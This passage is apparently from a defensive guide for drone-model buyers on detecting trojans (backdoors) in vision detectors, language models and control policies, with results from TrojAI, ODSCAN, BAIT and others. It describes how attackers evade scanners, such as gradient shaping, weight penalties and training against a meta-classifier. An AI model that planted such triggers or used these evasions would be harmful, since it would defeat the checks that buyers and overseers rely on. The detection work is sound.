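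The program also restricts the shape of the patch, because a trojan may respond to only one shape. Without this restriction, the search tends to produce scattered dots, which don't set off such a trojan. ODSCAN therefore confines the patch to a square, usually 5% to 10% of the image's width, and cuts a polygon out of it with four straight lines. Eight numbers define the lines, and the program adjusts these numbers together with the colours.

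A sharp edge would again leave the search without a slope, since a pixel is either inside or outside. ODSCAN softens it with the function

H(v) = tanh(γ · v) / 2 + 0.5

where *v* is positive on the inner side of a line and negative on the outer side, and γ sets how steep the edge is. With γ = 10, a pixel at *v* = 0.1 counts as 0.88 inside and one at −0.1 as 0.12. Moving the line slightly now changes the result slightly, and the program can tell which way to move it.

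A drone buyer should check how much ground the square covers in the camera's images. In an image 960 pixels wide, a square that spans 5% to 10% of the width is 48 to 96 pixels across. At 5 cm of ground per pixel, this is 2.4 to 4.8 m, about the width of a truck roof or more. The polygon can be smaller than the square, but a search for half-metre patches would probably work better with a smaller square.

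In the third phase, the program decides whether a pattern counts as a trigger. The success rate alone can't settle this, because some patches fool even a clean detector on more than half of the images, while a strict trigger shape often limits a reconstructed real trigger to a success rate of 50% to 70%. Cheng and colleagues found that a real trigger makes the detector more confident in its wrong answer, so ODSCAN calls a model trojaned only if a patch works on at least 60% of the images and the confidence reaches 0.8. In a trial on 24 models, the confidence rule raised accuracy by over 8%.

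### How well ODSCAN did

Reese and colleagues give ODSCAN's results in a passage written by its developers, who tested it on 594 models, 290 of them trojaned, from TrojAI's two object-detection rounds. ODSCAN reached an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for the scanners that the developers had adapted from image classification. About half of the models were clean, so guessing would have scored about 0.5.

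Results from TrojAI's own test server are better evidence, because the developers could not see the test models. ODSCAN scored a ROC-AUC of 0.951 in Round 10 and 0.926 in Round 13. A score of 0.926 means that, given a random trojaned model and a random clean one, ODSCAN rates the trojaned one as more suspicious about 93% of the time. The next-best entry in Round 13 scored 0.763, and the best method based on weight analysis scored 0.694. In Round 10, another entry beat ODSCAN with 0.963. The TrojAI report describes it as a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group, whereas Cheng and colleagues suspected it combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on other models.

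In Round 13, a scan took 430.8 seconds, or just over seven minutes, about 400 times faster than the 50-hour scanners. That is short enough for any buyer to scan every new version of a detector. TrojAI's time limit made sense for scanning hundreds of models, but a buyer with one model to approve could let the program run for a weekend and test more class pairs and patch sizes.

Cheng and colleagues also break down the results for models that the developers could see. The figures for detectors trained on DOTA, the set of overhead images, matter most for drones:

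| Images | Detector | Trojans found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead (DOTA) | SSD | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Overhead (DOTA) | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 13% | 93% |
| Everyday photos (COCO) | SSD | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Everyday photos (COCO) | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Street scenes with invented signs | SSD | 88% | 19% | 84% |
| Street scenes with invented signs | Faster R-CNN | 92% | 13% | 89% |
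| Street scenes with invented signs | DETR | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages for overhead images work out to 13 of 14 trojaned models found and one false alarm among 16 clean ones. That is a good result, but the sample is very small, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 66%.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had much less success with ODSCAN. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, they ran it on 216 detectors with trojans whose trigger relabels every object in the scene, hides every object or fills the picture with false ones. ODSCAN flagged none of them, and none of the 72 clean models either. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, however, it had found 29 of 30 trojans that relabel every object in view.

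The two teams used different images and mostly different detectors, which may explain part of the gap. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also say that ODSCAN looks only for patches of a single colour, and their triggers included chessboards. But the formulas in the *ODSCAN* paper let each pixel of the patch have its own colour, and Cheng and colleagues used them to reconstruct a trigger that was a picture of a traffic sign, though they had given the program the target class. Perhaps the teams ran different versions or settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues have a competing method, DistScan, which needs no trigger. It compares how often a detector proposes each class on clean images with how often that class occurred in the training data.

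The disagreement extends beyond whole-scene trojans. In a further 360 models, which included trojans that relabel or hide single objects, Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.58 for ODSCAN, not much better than guessing, and 0.87 for DistScan. A buyer therefore shouldn't expect ODSCAN to score 0.926 on every set of models. A sensible precaution is to plant a few trojans in detectors of the same type, trained on similar aerial images, and check whether the scanner finds them under the settings the buyer means to use.

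Scores in TrojAI also depended heavily on who wrote the detection software. In the February 2021 image-classification round, three teams used trigger inversion on the same models and scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Even so, Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

### Language models

Military and security tools now use language models too, and researchers have adapted trigger reconstruction to them. The search can't change one word gradually into another, since no word lies halfway between "truck" and "bus". So some earlier methods searched over weighted mixtures of every word in the vocabulary, then forced the mixture towards a single word.

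BAIT, from the same group as ODSCAN, looks for the attacker's chosen reply instead of the trigger. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and calculates the probability of each possible next one. Suppose a trojan makes it reply "No hostile activity in this sector" regardless of what the reports contain. Training on that sentence makes each word more likely to follow the ones before it, even without the trigger. If BAIT appends "No" to many ordinary prompts, "hostile" gets an unusually high average probability as the next word, then "activity", and so on. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if one sequence stays highly probable to the end. Its developers report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and it scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. The method depends on a fixed reply,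 so it is poorly suited to a trojan that writes different faulty code each time.

Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 returns to looking for the trigger and combines three signals. Language models memorise some of their training text, so the scanner has the model generate text, which may include pieces of the poisoned examples, and collects strings that recur. It then checks whether each string changes the distribution of the model's output, as a trigger that forces one reply would. It also checks the model's attention, the numbers that set how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. In trojaned versions of BERT, an older language model, a TrojAI team found that the trigger word drew attention to itself regardless of the surrounding text.

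*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 trojaned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. According to the paper, the method is mainly for fixed triggers in the weights and gives no formal guarantee. It may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near-copies of it.

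The memorisation step may not work when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, which wouldn't have set the trojan off. This experiment tested only the memorisation step, not the whole scanner, and the scanner is mainly meant for other kinds of trigger.

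Many language-model trojans respond to more than the exact trigger that was planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also produced the harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes the search easier, because a scanner can look for any of several working triggers.

### Triggers that the search can miss

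Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs by gradually enlarging the planted square. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask reconstructed for the target class was no smaller than those for the clean classes, so the test missed it. Clean classes need much larger masks in a model that distinguishes 1,283 faces, and there the test still found triggers covering 39% of the image. A large trigger is usually easier for a person to see, but a big plain tarpaulin looks ordinary from the air.

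In the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had a trojan. The reconstruction still worked, and each patch looked like its planted trigger, so a person looking through the patches could have caught trojans that the test missed. Looking at 43 small pictures takes little time, and a buyer should do it regardless of the anomaly index. When nine triggers led to the same class, one run found only one of them, which is enough to reject a model but not to repair it.

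Some triggers cover the whole picture, such as TrojAI's colour filters. A penalty on mask size steers the search away from them, and ODSCAN's polygon excludes them by design. ODSCAN's developers argue that attackers can rarely change an entire physical scene. That is mostly right for drones, but an attacker could wait for low evening sun to change the light across the scene. FeatureRE, another method from TrojAI, searches for regularities in the values inside the network as well as in the pixels. Its developers report 93% detection accuracy on image classifiers, including some with whole-image triggers. UNICORN searches for both a pattern and a way of transforming the image. Both methods' results are for classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work on an aerial detector with thousands of proposals.

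*BEAGLE* (2023) uses several attacks to illustrate how inversion becomes ineffective when the scanner doesn't know what form the attack takes. A scanner built to find patches may report that a model is clean when it contains another kind of trojan, and the buyer can't tell this result from a correct one.

A search that requires one patch to work on every class will also miss a trigger limited to one class of object. Wang, Yao and colleagues searched each pair of classes separately and found such a trojan in a model for handwritten digits. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. ODSCAN works with pairs from the start, but its later phases cover only the top five pairs from its first phase, which may not include the right one.

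Cheng and colleagues trained 40 object detectors with trojans that activate when two kinds of ordinary object appear together, and ODSCAN found 39 of them. They explain that one object serves as the trigger for the other, so ODSCAN can reconstruct a patch that resembles the trigger object. Their trojans didn't require the two objects to be a certain distance apart, which a more careful attacker might do.

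An attacker can also design a trojan to make the search fail. In an ordinary trojaned model, the output changes only slowly when someone alters an image that carries the trigger, so near-copies of the trigger still have some effect and guide the gradient search towards it. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP (gradient shaping) that removes this guidance by changing how the model responds around the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, trojans enhanced in this way evaded gradient-based detection without becoming less effective or less resistant to other defences. More computing time may not help against such a trojan, because nothing guides the search towards the trigger. Cheng and colleagues tried to evade ODSCAN with complicated patterns, triggers with several effects, and triggers that leave the detector less confident. All three methods failed, but none of them was gradient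 shaping.

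## Finding a trojan from the weights or by comparison with known models

Gradient shaping can hide a trigger from a search, but weight analysis doesn't search for one. A program examines the model's weights for traces that the trojan's training may have left, without running the model on any image. A single weight of 0.013 means nothing by itself, so the program compares weights with others in the same model, with a collection of reference models, or with the public model the supplier started from.

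### Marks in the weights

Training a trojan into a network changes weights in several layers. One might expect a trojaned model to have larger weights overall, since a small patch has to cause a large change in the output.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) compares the Frobenius norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) in clean and trojaned image classifiers from a September 2022 TrojAI round. The norms of the two groups overlapped so much that using them to identify trojaned models was no better than guessing. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mentions another experiment that found no statistically significant difference between the weights of clean and attacked models.

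Detectors therefore combine many weak signs. For each layer, a program may record the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A classifier then learns from labelled reference models which combinations of these values point to a trojan. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for one such program on simple malware filters and 0.95 on question-answering language models. On the object detectors of Round 13, which included aerial ones, it scored 0.75. That is a little above the 0.694 in the comparison with ODSCAN and far below ODSCAN's 0.926.

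### An outlier in the last layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test that examines only the last layer of an image classifier and needs no images or reference models. That layer has one row of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, *z*. The network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in a class's row and adds up the results to get that class's score. In most image classifiers, the features come from a function that turns negative values into zero, so no feature is negative.

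Each training image changes the row for class *i* as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) · z

Here yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, ŷᵢ is the network's probability for class *i*, and η is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. Training on a picture of a truck therefore adds some of its features to the "truck" row and subtracts some from every other row.

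In a clean model, each row gains only from pictures of its own class. If an attacker puts a small patch on cars, trucks and buses and labels them all "market stall", most of each vehicle stays visible, so the "market stall" row also gains from the vehicles' features. Since no feature is negative, that row's average weight rises above the averages of the other rows.

To find such a row, the program averages each row and calculates

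Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Suppose the eight rows of a vehicle classifier average −0.021, −0.019, −0.018, −0.017, −0.016, −0.015, −0.014 and 0.006. Then Q, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet, is 0.020 / 0.027, or 0.74. This exceeds the limit of 0.468 that the standard table for this test gives for eight values at 90% confidence, so the model looks trojaned and the last row gives the target class.

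Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI. For patch triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. For colour filters over the whole image, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but its table gives a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The rest of the table supports the higher figure, since even a miss rate of 4.7% came with a false-alarm rate of 44.6%.

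The test also failed on a trojaned model that estimates people's ages. The trojan raised the average of the target row by a relatively small amount, and that row had been unusually low before. The test can also miss a trojan with two target classes, because two high averages make each other less of an outlier. If the seventh row in the example averaged 0.004 instead of −0.014, Q would fall to 0.07 and the model would pass. A trojan that moves every class to the next one may produce no outlier.

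In an object detector, a trojan that hides trucks has "background" as its target class. The row of weights for background probably differs from the other rows even in a clean detector, because most proposals contain no object. Fields and colleagues tested only classifiers, so a drone buyer can learn very little from their error rates.

An attacker who knows the test can also train the network to pass it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty for any gap between the target row's average weight and that of the whole layer, which removed the outlier. Clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. They point out that the penalty left a new trace, a block of weights in the target row that had all moved to the same small negative value. But a buyer without a clean copy would hardly notice a 1.8-point loss in accuracy, and an attacker could try to smooth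 out the block as well.

### A linear classifier over sorted weights

A more general method treats the whole model as one long list of numbers, *T*, and estimates the probability that it is trojaned:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

The product w · T is the sum of the model's weights, each multiplied by a coefficient. A program fits the coefficients and the constant *b* to labelled reference models.

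A standard ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has about 11 million weights, and a standard Faster R-CNN detector has about 41 million. With only a few hundred reference models, a program could find millions of differences between the clean and trojaned ones by chance. To narrow the list, the method Reese and colleagues describe first puts the weights on a common scale. It then tests each block of weights separately, keeps the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from trojaned ones, and picks the 1,000 most useful weights within them.

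The order of the neurons causes another difficulty. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change the network's outputs. Two networks trained from different random starting weights therefore have no common neuron order, and the 5,000th weight in one has no counterpart in the other. The program can solve this by sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. The 5,000th number then has the same meaning in every model, but sorting removes the information about which neuron it came from.

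Sorting improved detection in networks that had started from random weights. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits, from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer that classifies traffic signs, and from 0.71 to 1.00 for a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs.

In TrojAI's Round 11, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for ResNet classifiers and from 0.98 to 0.81 for transformers. Those models had probably started from the same public networks, so their neurons were already in the same order and sorting discarded useful information. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another table in the same chapter lists a score of 0.99 for the whole round both with and without sorting.

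### Comparing a model with its parent

Many suppliers fine-tune a public network, called the parent, by training it further on their own images. A buyer who has the same parent can subtract its weights from those of the purchased model. This cancels out most of what the parent learned about edges, shapes and textures, and leaves the effects of the supplier's training and of any trojan added with it.

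A model trained from scratch has no such baseline. Two clean models trained on the same images from different random starts can work equally well but have very different weights. Reese and colleagues found that a common parent made detection much easier, and that weight analysis suited fine-tuned models while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. The TrojAI test team trained models from scratch whenever it could, partly to make the problem harder. It used public parents for object detectors and large language models because training them from scratch would have taken too much computing.

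The linear classifier's results allow a direct comparison. The table gives its ROC-AUC on unsorted weights, with and without subtracting a reference copy:

| TrojAI round | Reference copy subtracted | Not subtracted | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, everyday photos (Round 10) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers (Round 11) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, including aerial ones (Round 13) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
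| Language models that answer questions (Round 15) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In Round 10, the linear classifier did as well as the best of the other detectors. In Round 13, which had the models most like those in a drone, none of the classifier's seven configurations scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing.

Reese and colleagues don't establish why. When a related method failed in the same round, they suggested that the round's varied triggers might leave inconsistent marks in the weights. The number of reference models may also matter. Round 13 had 121 for three detector designs, or about 40 each, while Round 10 had 144 for two. A drone buyer who has the parent model should still compare the drone's model with it, but a pass from this kind of classifier would be weak evidence that the model is clean unless the classifier had first caught trojans in similar aerial detectors.

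Some checks against the parent don't need a classifier. If the supplier says it left the first ten layers unchanged, their weights should match the parent's exactly, as long as nobody compressed the model before the buyer received it. Reese and colleagues also describe attackers who download a public model, add a trojan and upload it again under a similar name. If a seller claims to offer an exact copy of a public model, any difference is a reason to reject it.

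Subtracting the parent's weights can't reveal a trojan that was already in the parent, because the trojan cancels out. The buyer therefore has to scan the parent separately. The supplier's vehicle classes differ from the parent's, so the last layer is probably new and can't be compared with the parent's.

### Why large models are harder

If a network needs nearly all its weights for its main task, a trojan has to change some of them noticeably. A large network with a simple task can spread the trojan over thousands of tiny changes that look like ordinary variation. For a fixed set of images and one kind of trigger, a TrojAI team found that weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. Part of the decline may come from the method, because a larger model yields more statistics and a classifier then needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter.

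This is a problem for a drone detector that has 41 million weights but only has to tell three kinds of vehicle apart. If two designs do the job equally well, the smaller one should be easier to check this way.

Computing power is another limit. One TrojAI team built a detector that accepts raw weights with the neurons in any order and learns which patterns indicate a trojan. On malware filters with a few small layers, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the team's version that used summaries of the weights. But analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which is 10 million weights and fewer than a ResNet-18 has, took more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card.

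The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI left models with more than seven billion weights largely unexplored. They conclude that models are growing faster than the defences.

### Detectors that learn from reference models

A detector can also learn from reference models which inputs to try. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection. It examines a model's outputs, so it works even if the buyer can run the model but not see its weights.

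The buyer first trains 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones on the same task as the purchased model. For each trojaned network, a program randomly picks the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target class and the share of poisoned images. These choices are random because the buyer doesn't know what a real attacker would choose.

The program then starts with ten images of random noise, called queries, and runs every network on them. It joins each network's ten sets of class scores into one list and passes it to a small second network, the meta-classifier, which estimates whether the first network has a trojan. Training adjusts the meta-classifier and the pixels of the ten queries together. After training, clean and trojaned networks tend to give different scores on the queries, though the queries needn't look like any trigger. To check the purchased model, the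 buyer runs it on the ten queries and gives the resulting scores to the meta-classifier.

Xu and colleagues report that the meta-classifier achieved an average ROC-AUC of over 0.97 on images, speech, electricity records and text. The reference models didn't have to be accurate. On small colour photographs, they classified only 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test, because Xu and colleagues assumed that the buyer has far less data than the supplier. The meta-classifier also detected trojans with larger triggers than any in its training set, and trojans that made a model label each class as the next one.

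A later comparison in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) is much less favourable to Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which classified only 58.1% of models correctly on average when the trojans had a single target class. The paper's own scanner, which uses images unlike those the model was trained on, classified 90.7% correctly. These accuracy figures depend on the chosen threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ROC-AUC of 0.97, which doesn't. The comparison also comes from a paper introducing a competing method. Even so, a buyer shouldn't count on Meta Neural Trojan Detection reaching a ROC-AUC of 0.97.

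The time needed depends on how long one network takes to train. A digit classifier took 12 seconds, so training 4,096 of them, plus 125 seconds for the meta-classifier, took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a model then took less than 3 milliseconds. If an aerial object detector takes six hours to train, 4,096 of them would take 2.8 years on one card. Xu and colleagues also got good results with 256 reference models, which would take 64 days. A buyer with ten cards could train those in a week, but would still need labelled aerial images and a training procedure that works for the supplier's design.

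An unusual architecture makes this more expensive, because nobody will have published reference models for it. The buyer could instead train reference models with common architectures. Xu and colleagues tested this on dog-versus-cat classifiers with six architectures, each time leaving the architecture under test out of the training set. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90, with only 32 test models for each architecture. None of the networks was an object detector. Object detectors produce thousands of proposals, which the method would first have to convert into a fixed-length list.

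An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can add the meta-classifier's score to the training loss, and the trojaned model then passes every time. Xu and colleagues counter this by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights and adjusting only the queries. This version scored between 0.76 and 0.97 against attackers who knew everything except those weights. The buyer can draw new random weights for each batch of models without retraining the reference models.

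### Control policies

Some drones also use a neural network, called a control policy, to choose their movements from sensor readings. The policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, which rewards it for good results. *TrojDRL* (2019) presents the first trojans planted in control policies during training. The attacker marks a small share of the inputs and changes their rewards. According to the paper, the leading defences for classifiers didn't work on these policies.

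Reese and colleagues describe a detector that measures how a policy's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. For an action score *a* and an input *x*, it calculates the derivative ∂a/∂x. If raising one input by 0.01 lowers the score for "move forward" by 0.05, the derivative is −5. The detector does this for every input and action in a set of ordinary situations, so it doesn't need the trigger. A second network, trained on known clean and trojaned policies, then uses these derivatives and a measure of the policy's uncertainty to classify the policy as clean or trojaned.

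TrojAI tested the detector on policies that cross a grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava. Lava ahead should count against moving forward in a clean policy, but in the trojaned policy that Reese and colleagues show, nothing counted against moving forward, even with no trigger present. The detector scored a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the first grid-world round and 0.98, without retuning, in the second, where the lava was placed randomly.

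These grid worlds are much simpler than real drone flight. The policy receives three whole numbers for each square in a seven-by-seven patch, 147 in all, and either moves one square or turns. A drone's policy receives noisy measurements many times a second and sets continuous motor speeds in changing wind. The grid-world trojans may also have been easy to find, since simple weight statistics scored 0.99 and 0.95 in TrojAI's two rounds with control policies.

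The test team also built a simulated wheeled vehicle, which is closer to the real problem. It senses distances in all directions and drives towards a target while other objects move around. Its trojan makes it head for an obstacle when those objects flank or follow it in a certain formation. An opponent could trigger a similar trojan in a drone by positioning a few vehicles. The scores of 0.99 and 0.98 don't cover this simulated vehicle.

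*PolicyCleanse* (2022) instead tracks the total reward over time, because a triggered policy may take several steps to fail. In its example, the difference in reward became clear after about 40 steps. A drone that makes ten decisions a second would take four seconds to reach that point, long enough to fly into a building, so a buyer would have to run the test in a simulator.

### Detection with few reference models

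TrojAI gave its teams fewer reference models as the programme went on, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned model. Most teams adapted their methods, according to Reese and colleagues. The linear classifier with sorted weights needed only 20 reference models to score above 0.95 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. It scored up to 0.99 even when the trigger type in the test differed from the one in training. A buyer could train 20 aerial detectors in five days at six hours each, though 20 may not be enough for such detectors, since the clothing networks had only three or five layers.

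Reese and colleagues rank a distillation test among the most successful with few reference models. In distillation, a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher" network. The buyer trains several students with the purchased model as the teacher, then compares their L1 norms (the sums of the absolute values of their weights) with the teacher's. If the teacher has a trojan, a statistical test shows a discrepancy.

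This is probably because the students learn from images without the trigger, so they don't learn the trojan. The 2024 comparison of Frobenius norms found that the norm of a single model does not show whether it has a trojan, but the students provide a baseline for this particular teacher. Differences in training could also cause a false alarm. Many training programs shrink the weights slightly at each step, and if the supplier used a stronger setting than the buyer, even a clean teacher would differ from its students. Reese and colleagues describe the test in a few sentences and give no scores, so a buyer would have to try it on known models first.

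Bajcsy and Majurski (2021), in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, wanted a test that needs no more computing power than a simple phone app. It compares the model with damaged copies of itself. The program first checks that the network's structure matches the published design. It then makes 5 to 15 copies and prunes each one, which means removing or weakening some of its filters, the small groups of weights that respond to patterns in an image. It measures each copy's accuracy on as few as ten clean images and combines the results:

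f = b₀ + b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + …

Here A₁ is the accuracy of the first pruned copy, A₂ that of the second, and so on. The idea is that a trojan occupies some of the filters, so removing filters lowers accuracy in a different pattern than in a clean model. The test saves computing time but still needs labelled reference models of the same architecture to set the coefficients.

Bajcsy and Majurski's test correctly classified 69.7% of the models in TrojAI's first round and 82.4% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. It took under a minute per model on average without a graphics card, although on a desktop computer with 192 gigabytes of memory. Half the models in the second round had a trojan, and the test missed about one in six of those, or 8.7% of all models. Bajcsy and Majurski also chose the best settings for each architecture using results on the same models, about 50 per architecture,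 so the test may well do worse on new models. A buyer could use it to decide which of many models to examine first, but not to approve a drone detector.

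## How much a scan result tells the buyer

A trojan scanner usually gives each model a score, and the buyer has to decide how high a score is too high. Published results seldom help with that decision because most report the ROC-AUC, which measures only how well the scanner ranks trojaned models above clean ones.

Suppose a scanner gives four trojaned models scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, and five clean models scores of 0.85, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. There are 20 ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned model has the higher score in 17 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 17/20, or 0.85.

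If the buyer rejects every model that scores above 0.5, the scanner catches three of the four trojans and wrongly flags one clean model. With a threshold of 0.25, it catches all four but wrongly flags two clean models. At 0.88, it flags no clean models but misses two trojans. The ROC-AUC is 0.85 whichever threshold the buyer chooses, because it covers all thresholds.

Two scanners with the same ROC-AUC can also make very different errors. For example, scanner A might score 90% of trojaned models above every clean model and the other 10% like clean models. Scanner B might give trojaned models the same distribution of scores as the most suspicious 10% of clean models. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but a buyer can catch 90% of trojans with A without any false alarms, while catching 90% with B means flagging 9% of clean models. A buyer should therefore ask for both the false alarm rate and the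 miss rate at a stated threshold.

TrojAI at first ranked its teams by cross-entropy. Each scanner had to output a probability that the model was trojaned, and the cross-entropy is the average of −ln(q), where *q* is the probability that the scanner gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the average most. A clean model with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.9 adds only 2.3, so teams could improve their results by making their scanners less confident. Reese and colleagues describe a team in Round 12 whose scanner output only 0 or 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another version from the same team had the best ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a cross-entropy of 0.244.

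### What an alarm and a pass mean

The chance that a flagged model has a trojan depends on how common trojans are among the models on offer, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 is trojaned, and the scanner catches 90% of trojans and flags 5% of clean models. Of 100,000 models, 100 are trojaned. The scanner catches 90 of these and misses 10. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models and passes 94,905.

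Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, so a flagged model has a trojan about 1.8% of the time. Of the 94,915 models that pass, 10 have a trojan, or about 1 in 9,500.

Now suppose that one supplier in ten is hostile and puts a trojan in every model it delivers. If all suppliers deliver the same number of models, 10,000 of the 100,000 are trojaned. The same scanner catches 9,000 of them and raises 4,500 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct. But the 86,500 models that pass now include 1,000 trojaned ones.

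| Share of models with a trojan | Chance of a trojan after an alarm | Chance of a trojan after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |

A buyer can do this calculation quickly with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a trojan by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a pass divides them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Since the true share of trojaned models is unknown, the buyer can try several values and see whether the decision changes. A 1.8% chance of a trojan after an alarm doesn't justify accusing a supplier, but it is a good reason to spend a few days on the model, for instance by printing the reconstructed patch and flying a drone over it.

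When trojans are rare, the chance that a flagged model has one depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate. Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% raises that chance only from 1.8% to 1.9%, while halving the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% raises it from 1.8% to 3.5%.

The probability a scanner reports needs the same correction for how common trojaned models are. If a score of 0.92 is accurate for a collection in which half the models are trojaned, as in most TrojAI rounds, the odds that the scanned model is trojaned are 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1. Where only one model in 1,000 is trojaned, a model with the same score has about a 1.1% chance of being trojaned.

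The error rates are uncertain. ODSCAN raised one false alarm on 16 clean aerial detectors, so its true false-alarm rate for such models could plausibly be between 0.2% and 30%. If one model in 1,000 is trojaned, 37% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate, but only 0.3% at the higher rate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a developer would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

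### Natural trojans in clean models

Some false alarms occur because the scanner has found a real weakness that nobody planted. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports one in a public image classifier. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the corner of a picture made the classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak.

Seen from a drone, white vans and ambulances may differ mainly in a red cross on the roof. A scanner searching for a patch that makes the network classify vans as ambulances will find that cross. The network has learned a sensible distinction, but the cross behaves like a planted trigger because it is a small patch that flips one class into another. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in TrojAI's Round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted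 ones.

Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. To find clean models that might have them, they took each team's best scanner and listed the clean test models that at least half of these scanners got wrong. In most rounds, these were between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Among the object detectors of Round 10, they were 8 of 72. In Round 2, where the leading scanner already had a filter for natural triggers, they were only 2 of 72. The much higher figure of 40% counts models in which a search can find a suspicious patch, whether or not the finished scanners get them wrong.

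To see whether these misclassified models had anything in common, the testers compared their settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the misclassified set. In several, but not all, rounds, the misclassified models had undergone stronger adversarial training, in which a developer trains the network on deliberately disturbed inputs to make it harder to fool. Yet Liu and colleagues write that IARPA introduced adversarial training in Round 3 to suppress natural triggers. The testers didn't show that this training causes false alarms, but a buyer who asks the supplier to harden a drone detector against adversarial patches should measure the scanner's false-alarm rate on models hardened in the same way.

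This comparison doesn't show that the misclassified models had natural triggers. The testers looked for such triggers directly in the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11, both clean and trojaned. They searched for patches that would make each model misread signs, and repeated each search five times from different random starts. They placed patches in the background and on the sign, where the small ones covered 5% to 15% of the sign's area.

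Large patches worked on nearly everything, since a patch that fills most of a sign effectively replaces it. Small patches on signs are more informative because they resemble the planted triggers. Except for those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. In trojaned models, patches that worked more than 80% of the time were often rediscoveries. When the search started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's target class. The patch's design also mattered, as small squares of random noise or pictures of unknown signs almost always worked less than 10% of the time.

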